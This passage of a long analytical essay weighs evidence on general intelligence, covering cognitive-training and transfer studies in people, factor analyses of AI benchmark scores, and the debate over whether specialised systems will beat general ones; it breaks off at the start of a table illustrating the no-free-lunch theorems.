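The psychologist Franck Ramus objected on different grounds, arguing that there is no evolutionary puzzle to solve. If general intelligence emerges from many abilities that are each useful on their own, natural selection never had to favour general intelligence itself. The mutualism model describes how this could happen, and Burkart and colleagues accept that it may apply to animals. They add that larger brains take longer to mature, which would give abilities more time to help each other grow.

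Ramus's view fits the evidence from primates at least as well as theirs. If it is right, chimpanzees could score higher than macaques on many tasks because many separate abilities had improved. The ranking would be real for those tasks, but it would give much less reason to expect chimpanzees to do better at a task outside the set, such as finding thousands of buried seeds.

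## Whether training one skill improves others

Correlations between scores show which abilities go together, but not whether a change in one would change the rest. Training experiments come closer to answering that, because researchers improve one ability and then measure others. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the practised one near transfer, and improvement on tasks unlike it far transfer. For somebody who practises remembering lists of digits, getting better at remembering lists of letters would be near transfer, and getting better at geometry would be far transfer. The difference is a matter of degree that depends on how many features the two tasks share.

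If the mind is a collection of specialised abilities, as premise 2 of the argument from niches holds, far transfer should be rare. It is rare, but there are other possible explanations.

### How to test for transfer

People usually do better on a test the second time they take it, so a training study needs a control group that also takes it twice. The effect size, d, is the extra gain of the trained group, measured in standard deviations:

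$$d = \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation before training}}$$

If trained people gain 8 points, controls gain 5 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.3.

Between the tests, a passive control group does nothing, while an active control group spends the same period on some other demanding activity, such as searching for shapes on a screen. The difference matters a great deal because people who have spent weeks on what they believe is brain training may expect to improve and try harder on the final test. Only an active control group accounts for this effect.

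A good study also uses several tests of each ability. Someone might learn a trick that helps with one kind of puzzle, and if that puzzle were the only test, researchers would mistake the trick for better reasoning.

Even when individual studies are sound, the published ones may be a biased selection. With 20 people in each group, which is typical of this research, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.1 and journals prefer significant results, the small studies that appear in print will exaggerate it. One correction fits a line to the published results:

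$$d_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i$$

SE is the standard error of study i, which measures its imprecision and is larger in small studies. The intercept, b₀, estimates the effect in a study of unlimited size. Suppose the average effect is 0.35 in studies with a standard error of 0.3, and 0.15 in those with a standard error of 0.1. The line then gives an effect of 0.05 at a standard error of zero.

### From rectangles to working memory

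The early experiments had none of these safeguards. *The influence of improvement in one mental function* (Woodworth and Thorndike, 1901) tested six people. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and were told the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they had improved at judging rectangles, but nearly all of them had improved less at judging other shapes. Some of the skill was specific to particular sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42, though these figures come from only ten guesses at each area.

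They concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. For instance, someone who has learned that they tend to guess too low can make the same correction for a triangle. The experiment had only six people and no untrained group. But the lack of an untrained group should have made transfer look larger than it was, because people would have done better on the final test even without the training.

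A century later, working memory, which correlates strongly with g, looked like a promising exception. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* explains why researchers wanted to train it. If differences in working memory cause differences in intelligence, enlarging someone's working memory should make them more intelligent.

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that training working memory improved fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on what one already knows. Half of about 70 young adults practised a task called the dual n-back for around 25 minutes a day. In this task, a square appears in one position after another while a voice reads out letters. The player signals whenever the position or the letter is the same as it was n steps earlier,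 and n rises as the player improves. Different groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Afterwards, the trained participants did better than the controls on a test of reasoning about patterns. Training accounted for 7% of the variation in scores, and longer training went with larger gains.

This would be far transfer, since the patterns in the reasoning test have nothing obvious in common with squares and letters. But the control groups did no training, and each participant took only one reasoning test. In 2009, the psychologist David Moody pointed out that the group that trained for the shortest time had taken a different reasoning test from the others, so the larger gains after longer training may partly reflect the change of test.

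In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger design. Just over 70 young adults completed it. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of visual search, and a third did no training. Everyone took tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and other abilities before, halfway through and after the training, with several tests for each ability. Both trained groups got much better at the task they practised, but the n-back group did not improve more than the other two groups on any ability test.

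One study of this size could easily miss a small effect, but others had the same result. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects and with no training. The gains on the practised tasks were still there six months later, but neither trained group had improved on anything else. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, also found no benefit from six weeks of online training compared with either practice at speeded tasks or no contact.

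### Combining the studies

Reviewers of the same studies disagreed for a while. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined experiments on n-back training and found an average effect of 0.24 on fluid intelligence. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, critics replied that this review omitted eligible studies, ignored differences between groups before training, and didn't separate active from passive controls rigorously enough. When other researchers looked only at experiments with active controls, the effect disappeared.

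Au and his colleagues reasonably replied that if expectations were responsible, active controls should improve more than passive ones, and in their data they did not. So placebo effects may not be the whole explanation. But this isn't enough to support the original claim, because the effect still shows up mainly in the weaker studies, for reasons nobody has identified.

*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved scores on other working memory tasks, but it did not convincingly improve reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when compared with active control groups, which did a different activity instead. If gains in working memory had caused gains in these other abilities, studies with larger working memory gains should have found larger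 gains in the other abilities too, but they did not.

The widest review is *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, a 2019 meta-analysis of meta-analyses by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues. It covers 21,968 participants and includes music lessons, chess lessons, video games and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise. For near transfer, they looked only at working memory training and found an average effect of 0.30 on other memory tasks. This fell to 0.24 with active controls and to 0.19 after also correcting for publication bias. The table shows their results for far transfer before that correction, with the number of samples in brackets.

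| Training | Any control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 (18) | 0.08 (12) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.09 (27) |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 (32) | −0.02 (16) |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 (16) | 0.03 (6) |
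| Video games, older adults | 0.04 (10) | −0.03 (4) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 (11) | 0.08 (8) |
| All of these | 0.12 (233) | 0.04 (134) |

After also correcting for publication bias, they put the overall effect with active controls at zero. The correction is open to criticism because, when their test found no clear sign of an effect, they generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. This hardly matters in most cases, because the uncorrected effects with active controls are already tiny. Action video games are an exception, since their effect was no smaller with active controls and only the correction removed it.

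The evidence on chess is also thin. Most of the studies did not meet the review's standards, often because they had no test before the lessons or let children choose whether to take part. The results of the three with active controls are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit with an effect size of 0.25. Strong chess players may well be cleverer than average, but this doesn't show that chess made them cleverer, because people who learn quickly are more likely to become strong players.

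### The ACTIVE trial

The best counter-evidence comes from a trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a passive control group. Each kind of training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. In the speed training, people found objects that appeared on a computer screen for shorter and shorter times. A randomly chosen group of those who had completed at least eight sessions received booster sessions about one and three years later.

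People improved mainly at what they had practised. Right after the training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved in speed and 74% of the reasoning group in reasoning, but only 26% of the memory group in memory. UF Health's *Decades later brain training lowers dementia risk* reports that after five years, all the trained groups reported less difficulty than the controls with tasks such as cooking and managing money. This might be far transfer, but the participants rated themselves and knew whether they had been trained, which could have biased their answers.

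The latest follow-up avoids this problem. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, looked for dementia diagnoses in the insurance records of 2,021 participants. They found one for 48.7% of the controls and 39.8% of those who had speed training and were assigned to boosters. After adjusting for age, health and other differences, they report a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.95), which means that at any given time, undiagnosed people in the boosted group were being diagnosed at three-quarters of the rate of undiagnosed controls.

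An effect of this size would be remarkable after so little training, and the trial was large and randomised. But there are several reasons for caution:

- Speed training without boosters had no apparent effect (hazard ratio 1.01). Across everyone assigned to speed training, the ratio was 0.87, almost the same as for memory (0.85) and reasoning (0.88), and none of these three differed significantly from no effect.
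- Only people who had finished most of their initial training could get boosters, and such people may be healthier or more conscientious than the average control. Comparing them with others who finished but got no boosters is fairer. That gives a ratio of 0.81, with an interval that reaches 1.00.
- The interval for the main result implies a p-value of about 0.02. There were six groups, one with and one without boosters for each kind of training. If none of the training worked, the chance that at least one group would differ this much from the controls would be roughly one in ten.
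- The preregistration did not mention the boosters, though they had been part of the trial's design from the start. One author owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

Even if the effect is real, training might delay the disease, or help people cope with its early stages, without making a healthy person better at unrelated tasks. *Novel findings two decades following cognitive training*, a 2019 abstract by Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of whom also co-wrote the trial paper, states that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities. So the trial is a good reason to test speed training again, preferably with active controls, but it is weak evidence on whether people have a general ability.

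### Schooling

Children spend far more time at school than anybody spends on brain training. The effect of schooling on intelligence is hard to measure because children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in education longer. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that had a way around this problem. Some, for example, used changes in the law that forced one year's pupils to stay at school longer than the previous year's. Others compared children of almost the same age who started school a year apart because of their birthdays. Extra schooling raised scores on tests of mental ability. Sala and colleagues, who are sceptical about training in general, accept that this benefit is relatively consistent, though they call it modest.

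Schooling might raise test scores by raising g or by improving many particular skills. If it raises g, scores should rise on every test in proportion to the test's g loading. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations in g, for example, should raise scores by 0.16 on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.12 on a test with a loading of 0.6. If schooling improves particular skills, the gains should depend on what the school teaches. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 2015, using data on Scots born in 1936 who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. People with more education had higher scores at 70 than their scores at 11 would predict. The best-fitting model connected education directly to particular tests, with no effect on g.

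That evidence comes from one group of people who were not randomly assigned to more education, but an American study points the same way. In 2014 Amy Finn and colleagues reported that some Boston schools were good at raising their pupils' state exam results but had little effect on their working memory, speed or fluid reasoning. So schooling probably works mainly by teaching particular skills. This would still improve results on many kinds of test, because schools teach many things. A child who has learned new words, practised arithmetic and got used to following written instructions will do better on many parts of an intelligence test through near transfer alone.

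### What follows from weak far transfer

The training results don't show whether people lack a general ability or have one that practice does not change. In either case, we would expect little far transfer, meaning improvement in skills unlike the one trained.

An ability can be useful for many tasks and still be hard to train. Sharp eyesight, for example, helps with reading, driving and recognising faces. Practising with small print may make someone better at guessing blurred letters, but it does not sharpen their eyes, so it will not help them make out a road sign in an unfamiliar alphabet.

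Spearman's model also allows practice to raise one test score without raising others. In the model, a score is partly g and partly something specific to the test. Suppose practice adds one standard deviation to the specific part of a test with a g loading of 0.8. The score on that test rises by 0.6 standard deviations and scores on all other tests stay the same, but g still affects every test as much as before. Anyone arguing against general ability therefore has to explain the correlations between tests, which training studies don't remove.

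The training studies are evidence against the claim that these programmes raise general ability by a useful amount. If a programme raised g by 0.2 standard deviations, scores on a test with a g loading of 0.7 would rise by 0.14. Detecting that reliably in a single study would take about 800 people in each group, far more than any of these experiments had. But when Sala and colleagues pooled all the comparisons with active controls, the average effect was 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.14.

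Much smaller effects are still possible, and some theories predict them. In the mutualism model, where abilities help one another grow, a lasting improvement in one of the 16 abilities would raise each of the others by a sixth as much, so an improvement of 0.3 would add 0.05 to each. These gains would take time to appear, but the review included only tests taken right after training.

The evidence on far transfer comes mostly from weeks or months of practice at a few kinds of activity, which is too little to support Sala and colleagues' claim that the lack of far transfer is an invariant of human cognition. Even if the claim were true, it would not show how much AI systems gain on one task from training on another. So far, though, longer training has not done better. *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, a forum post, describes a study in which two years of practice improved working memory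 but not the ability underlying a set of intelligence tests. Scores rose on some of those tests and fell on others.

It is also unclear why the benefits of working memory training don't carry over to untrained tasks. Perhaps the training doesn't increase people's working memory and only teaches them ways of handling certain tasks. Sala and colleagues prefer this explanation because working memory is so important to reasoning that a real increase should have had wide benefits. But *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* also discusses the possibility that untrained tasks require other abilities that the training doesn't improve, such as switching between tasks or suppressing distractions. In that case, people might have gained some capacity without being able to benefit from it.

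The best-supported conclusion is that expertise consists largely of narrow knowledge, though most of the evidence comes from studies of experts themselves. In the late 1970s William Chase and Anders Ericsson had a student practise repeating lists of digits until he could remember nearly 80. The student, a keen runner, memorised the digits in groups by treating them as running times. When they gave him letters, he could remember only about six. Chase and Herbert Simon had similarly found that a chess master who looks at a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back in place, but has hardly any advantage over a beginner when the pieces are arranged at random.

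These experiments keep the task almost the same and remove only the familiar patterns, so a general improvement in memory cannot explain the expert's performance. Training studies support this conclusion. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that children improved on memory tasks in proportion to how closely the tasks resembled the training.

This kind of specialisation supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because experts learn their narrow skills, as people learn to read. Somebody who spent years on chess could have spent them on the violin or Latin instead. A way of learning that can produce all of these skills is fairly general, even if each skill is of little use outside its own subject.

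Woodworth and Thorndike noted that their experiments tested whether practice at one skill makes people better at another, but not whether it helps them learn the other skill faster. Most later studies have the same gap, because they compare scores at the end of training rather than how quickly people then learn something new. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills, so under his definition the speed of later learning would be more important to measure.

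## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Premise 3 of the argument from niches fails for the abilities that psychologists usually test in people, because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. Researchers have checked whether the same is true of AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Either every benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, or a single ability accounts for all the correlations between scores.

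The scores are much closer to what a single ability would produce, but this result is harder to interpret than the same result in people. Psychologists test people from a fairly stable population, whereas Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI models come out one after another, each designed to improve on its predecessors. Because recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, scores on any two benchmarks would correlate even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. Different models also learn from much the same internet text. And unlike people, models are built by developers who know which benchmarks exist and work to raise scores on them.

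### From three factors to one

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained about 66% of the variance. The factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled people's accumulated knowledge more than their ability to solve new problems.

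Later studies have also mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creativity, where one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six domains. That factor still explained 76.8% after the effect of fluid reasoning was removed.

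*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes the newest scores, taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It covers 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, explained 79% of the variance. Some of these entries are the same model at different reasoning settings.

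The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu counted one using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors that random scores would produce. Aviya Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule and counted eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Most benchmarks test things developers want models to do. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use on people. In one, the model must name a colour label while ignoring a conflicting colour word. In another, it must say where a character in a story wrongly believes an object is. The first component explained only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept two dimensions.

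| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |

As in the animal studies, these shares depend on the number of tests, so average correlations are a fairer comparison. The average is about 0.8 on Zhu's benchmarks. On the psychological tasks, a share of 39% implies an average of about 0.34, which is close to that of a typical set of human tests. Only one of the 13 psychological tasks was noisy, so unreliable tests do not explain the difference.

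Hou and colleagues also sorted their tasks into five traditional groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. They predicted each score from the general dimension, with and without the model's other scores in the same group. Adding those scores reduced the error by only 3%, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. So there is little sign that models' abilities divide the way psychologists divide human ones. But a task may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person. In the memory tasks, for example, the earlier material usually stayed visible to the model.

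### Release dates and model size

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), writing code (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). The first component explained 90% of the variance, far more than it does in people.

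Steady progress could produce much of this. A model's release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If date were the only thing linking the two benchmarks, their correlation would be

$$r=\sqrt{0.47\times0.72}\approx0.58$$

The other benchmarks fall between these two, so date alone would make every pair correlate at between 0.47 and 0.72. The first component would then explain between 58% and 78% of the variance, according to its formula. A general factor about as large as those in several other studies could therefore appear even if models' abilities had nothing in common except that they all improved over time.

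To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. A model that beat the trend on one benchmark usually beat it on the others. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, so progress over time explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks.

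Zhu did the same with the 2026 scores. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Adjusting for date does not remove the effect of size, because developers release large and small models at the same time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in that data from 0.64 to 0.48. In Hou and colleagues' psychological tasks, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Controlling for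 size reduced the component's share of the variance from 39% to 27%.

Size is also a possible explanation for the general factor, however, and not only a nuisance. If adding parameters makes a model better at law, chemistry and programming without separate work on each, then size is a common cause of its abilities, and one much easier to identify than any proposed cause of g in people. The correlation between size and scores does not establish this, because developers also tend to train larger models on more data.

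### Is the general factor getting weaker?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four of his benchmarks but not GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
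| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so all abilities rose together. Later they began to specialise. Some built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of steps before answering.

The figure of 64% is based on four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test it statistically. Even random scores for four models on four benchmarks would, on average, give a first component of about 60%, so the last row of the table is almost no evidence about whether the general factor has weakened.

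The earlier fall has a little more support. With all five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Krakauer regards this as real divergence between models, because a six-month period leaves little time for a general upward trend. But each figure comes from only seven models, so the difference could be due to chance. Some benchmarks may also have been too easy by then. When most models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and partly noise, which lowers correlations even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

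Zhu's 2026 data also show little sign of a collapse, since parallel analysis still found a single factor after adjusting for release date. When DeepSeek V3 was added to the data, the factor's direction, meaning how much weight it gives each benchmark, changed by only 6.4 degrees. Krakauer emphasizes this change, but two sets of weights that differ by so small an angle are almost identical.

Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs, with knowledge improving at the expense of coding, for instance. His evidence is that once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. This is nearly what arithmetic requires. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. What remains must add up to about zero, and a model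 that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With k benchmarks that vary equally, the average remaining correlation is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}=-\frac{1}{4}=-0.25$$

The negative correlations therefore don't show that improving one ability damages another. The few positive ones are more informative. Advanced science still correlated with competition mathematics (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). These pairs suggest that models have different strengths, but the second component, which separates the pairs, explains only about 7% of the variance.

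### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding required entirely separate abilities, we would expect a much larger gap. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's analysis swaps the figures for same-category and different-category pairs, probably by mistake, since the summary says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

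Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. The first component explained about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

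Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component:

- In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on superficially unrelated tasks. A developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything.
- In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Their scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay for the work on each.

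Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Thomson's dice showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. The same can happen in the contingent world, but for a different reason, which is that developers with more money and skill improve everything at once.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries is stronger evidence. Much of this spending would be unnecessary if improving one underlying ability were enough. However, training on material for one industry could also improve performance far outside it.

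To tell the explanations apart, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and developers have not trained for. Scores on it should correlate with general capability if there is one deep ability, but only weakly if developers raise each ability separately. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the famous ones are a biased sample.

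The psychological tasks come fairly close to providing this test, because developers have little obvious reason to pay to improve a model's performance on them. The weak correlations that Hou and colleagues found between these tasks therefore favour the contingent explanation. But Haznitrama and colleagues found evidence against it. They gave ten models versions of three psychological tests, covering abstract puzzles, keeping track of a search, and noticing when a hidden rule changes. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. Yet their scores on puzzles shown as pictures hardly correlated with the standard benchmarks (0.09). With so few models, neither figure is precise.

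Training experiments would be more decisive, because researchers could improve a model at one task and measure whether it improved at others. Until the question is settled, the general factor is a better guide to performance on tasks developers care about than on tasks nobody has worked on. If the factor is deep, a model that improves greatly on the usual benchmarks should also improve at things nobody thought to test. If it is contingent, that improvement might never come unless somebody funded work on it. Even then, Epoch AI points out, broad progress could continue for a long time as long as investment did.

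### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever causes the correlations, they make it reasonable to summarise a model's scores in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, few models have been tested on all of them, so the index uses models tested on several to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. If many models score 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, the new one is harder. A model gets a higher index score for doing well on harder benchmarks. The index can therefore compare an old model with a recent one even if they have no benchmarks in common.

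Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out by hiding a benchmark and predicting its scores from models' results on the rest. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The average did better than the factors with tree-based prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate here. So one number accounts for most of the differences between these models.

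*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should measure generality without assuming that an underlying intelligence produces it. The paper defines generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from some environment. This definition makes no claim about what is inside the model, but someone still has to decide how often each task occurs in the environment, which amounts to choosing weights. The choice will usually matter little among models with strongly correlated scores.

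A single index is much less adequate when the comparison includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles but hardly better than chance on multiple-choice questions in advanced science. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions. Premise 3 can therefore be false when language models are compared with one another but largely true when they are compared with people.

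In August 2026, researchers tried to solve this problem by extending the index to four axes, which they interpreted as fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and older question-answering tests. They included nine groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. By their estimates, the best models had passed every human group on science, although those benchmarks mostly reward broad recall. The models had probably passed the average person but not the experts on fluid intelligence, and were at about the level of a skilled generalist on long tasks.

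These positions are much less certain than the need for more than one axis. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation did not produce a single set of axes until the researchers assumed, among other things, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis and that new models in a series tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

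### Measuring what each task demands

The ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) Team thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for discovering what AI systems can do, because it misses any ability that nearly all the models in a sample have, or that nearly all of them lack. Factor analysis has the same limitation with people, but the human population changes slowly, while the population of AI models changes every few months. A factor could therefore appear or disappear because researchers tested a different generation of models. The team also objects that the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on which models and benchmarks it includes.

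They add that such uneven performance is inconsistent with models having only one to three underlying capabilities. It would be inconsistent only if factors were a complete list of abilities, and they are not, because weaknesses that all current models share produce no factor.

ADeLe starts with a list of 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, instead of looking for abilities in the scores. The researchers rate every question using a detailed guide that describes each level of demand. They then work out how often a model succeeds at each level, which gives a profile of how far each ability goes. For example, a model might handle questions that need three or four steps of reasoning but fail at questions that need ten.

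The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with those that their questions required. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists did not overlap. Some correlations between benchmarks may therefore arise because tests with different names require the same abilities. A test of reasoning and a test of scientific knowledge, for instance, might both depend mainly on understanding long questions.

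If the profiles describe real abilities, they should predict how models perform on new tasks. The team tested this on 15 models by measuring how well predictions separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On kinds of task the predictor had not seen, the predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85, only slightly worse than on familiar ones. This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, though it does not show that these 18 abilities are the right ones. The team says the initial choice of abilities matters less than whether researchers test the predictions that follow from it.

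ADeLe has an advantage for comparing unlike minds, because a question's demands do not depend on which systems attempt it. In principle, researchers could put people and machines on the same 18 scales and compare them ability by ability. If one scored at least as high as the other on every scale and higher on at least one, researchers could rank them without deciding how much each ability should count. But the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, so the published profiles are of little use for judging models in late 2026.

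## Whether specialists must beat generalists

General models lead most benchmarks, but some researchers think specialised systems will eventually do better. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution specialised the human mind for survival in the physical world and that its apparent generality is an illusion. They want engineers to give up on artificial general intelligence and aim for systems that adapt quickly to new tasks. On their view, premise 2 of the argument from niches would also apply to machines. Machines did not evolve, but their resources are limited, and a system that spreads its resources over every task might lose to systems that each do one.

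Their main example is chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player ever, yet computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. LeCun had made the same point on a podcast in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that playing well means searching a tree of possible moves, which people lack the memory and speed to do.

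Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

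Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans have neither universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's measure describes it, nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, the ability to adapt to any computable task. Real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

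Neither theoretical argument settles much. A cheap programmable calculator is also approximately a Turing machine, so being one is no sign of intelligence. The argument about tiny fractions applies to every possible learner, so it doesn't show that a mind is specialised. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and there are more than 10³⁰⁸ rules for sorting those combinations into two groups. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the answer for every combination.

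Hassabis's point about invention is stronger, because it concerns tasks that people care about and that evolution could not have prepared them for. It is compatible with LeCun's point about chess, because people can learn many unfamiliar things fairly well even if a machine can be much better at some of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal that is also very broad. A system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to beat humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They measure success by how quickly the system learns, which makes their proposal similar to Chollet's. They disagree with supporters of general intelligence more about how to build AI than about what would be worth building. They predict that a single AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

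### The no-free-lunch theorems

Part of their case, like Hoel's in 2017, rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. According to the version for learning, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average, if every possible way of labelling those cases is equally likely.

A small example shows why. A learner sees one point labeled 1 and has to guess the labels of two others, each of which is 0 or 1. The table shows the number of correct labels for three guesses. The last column shows the probability of each outcome in a more orderly world, where each unseen label independently has a 0.9 probability of matching the seen one.

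| True labels | Guess 1, 1 | Guess 0, 0 | Guess 1, 0 | Chance in the orderly world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
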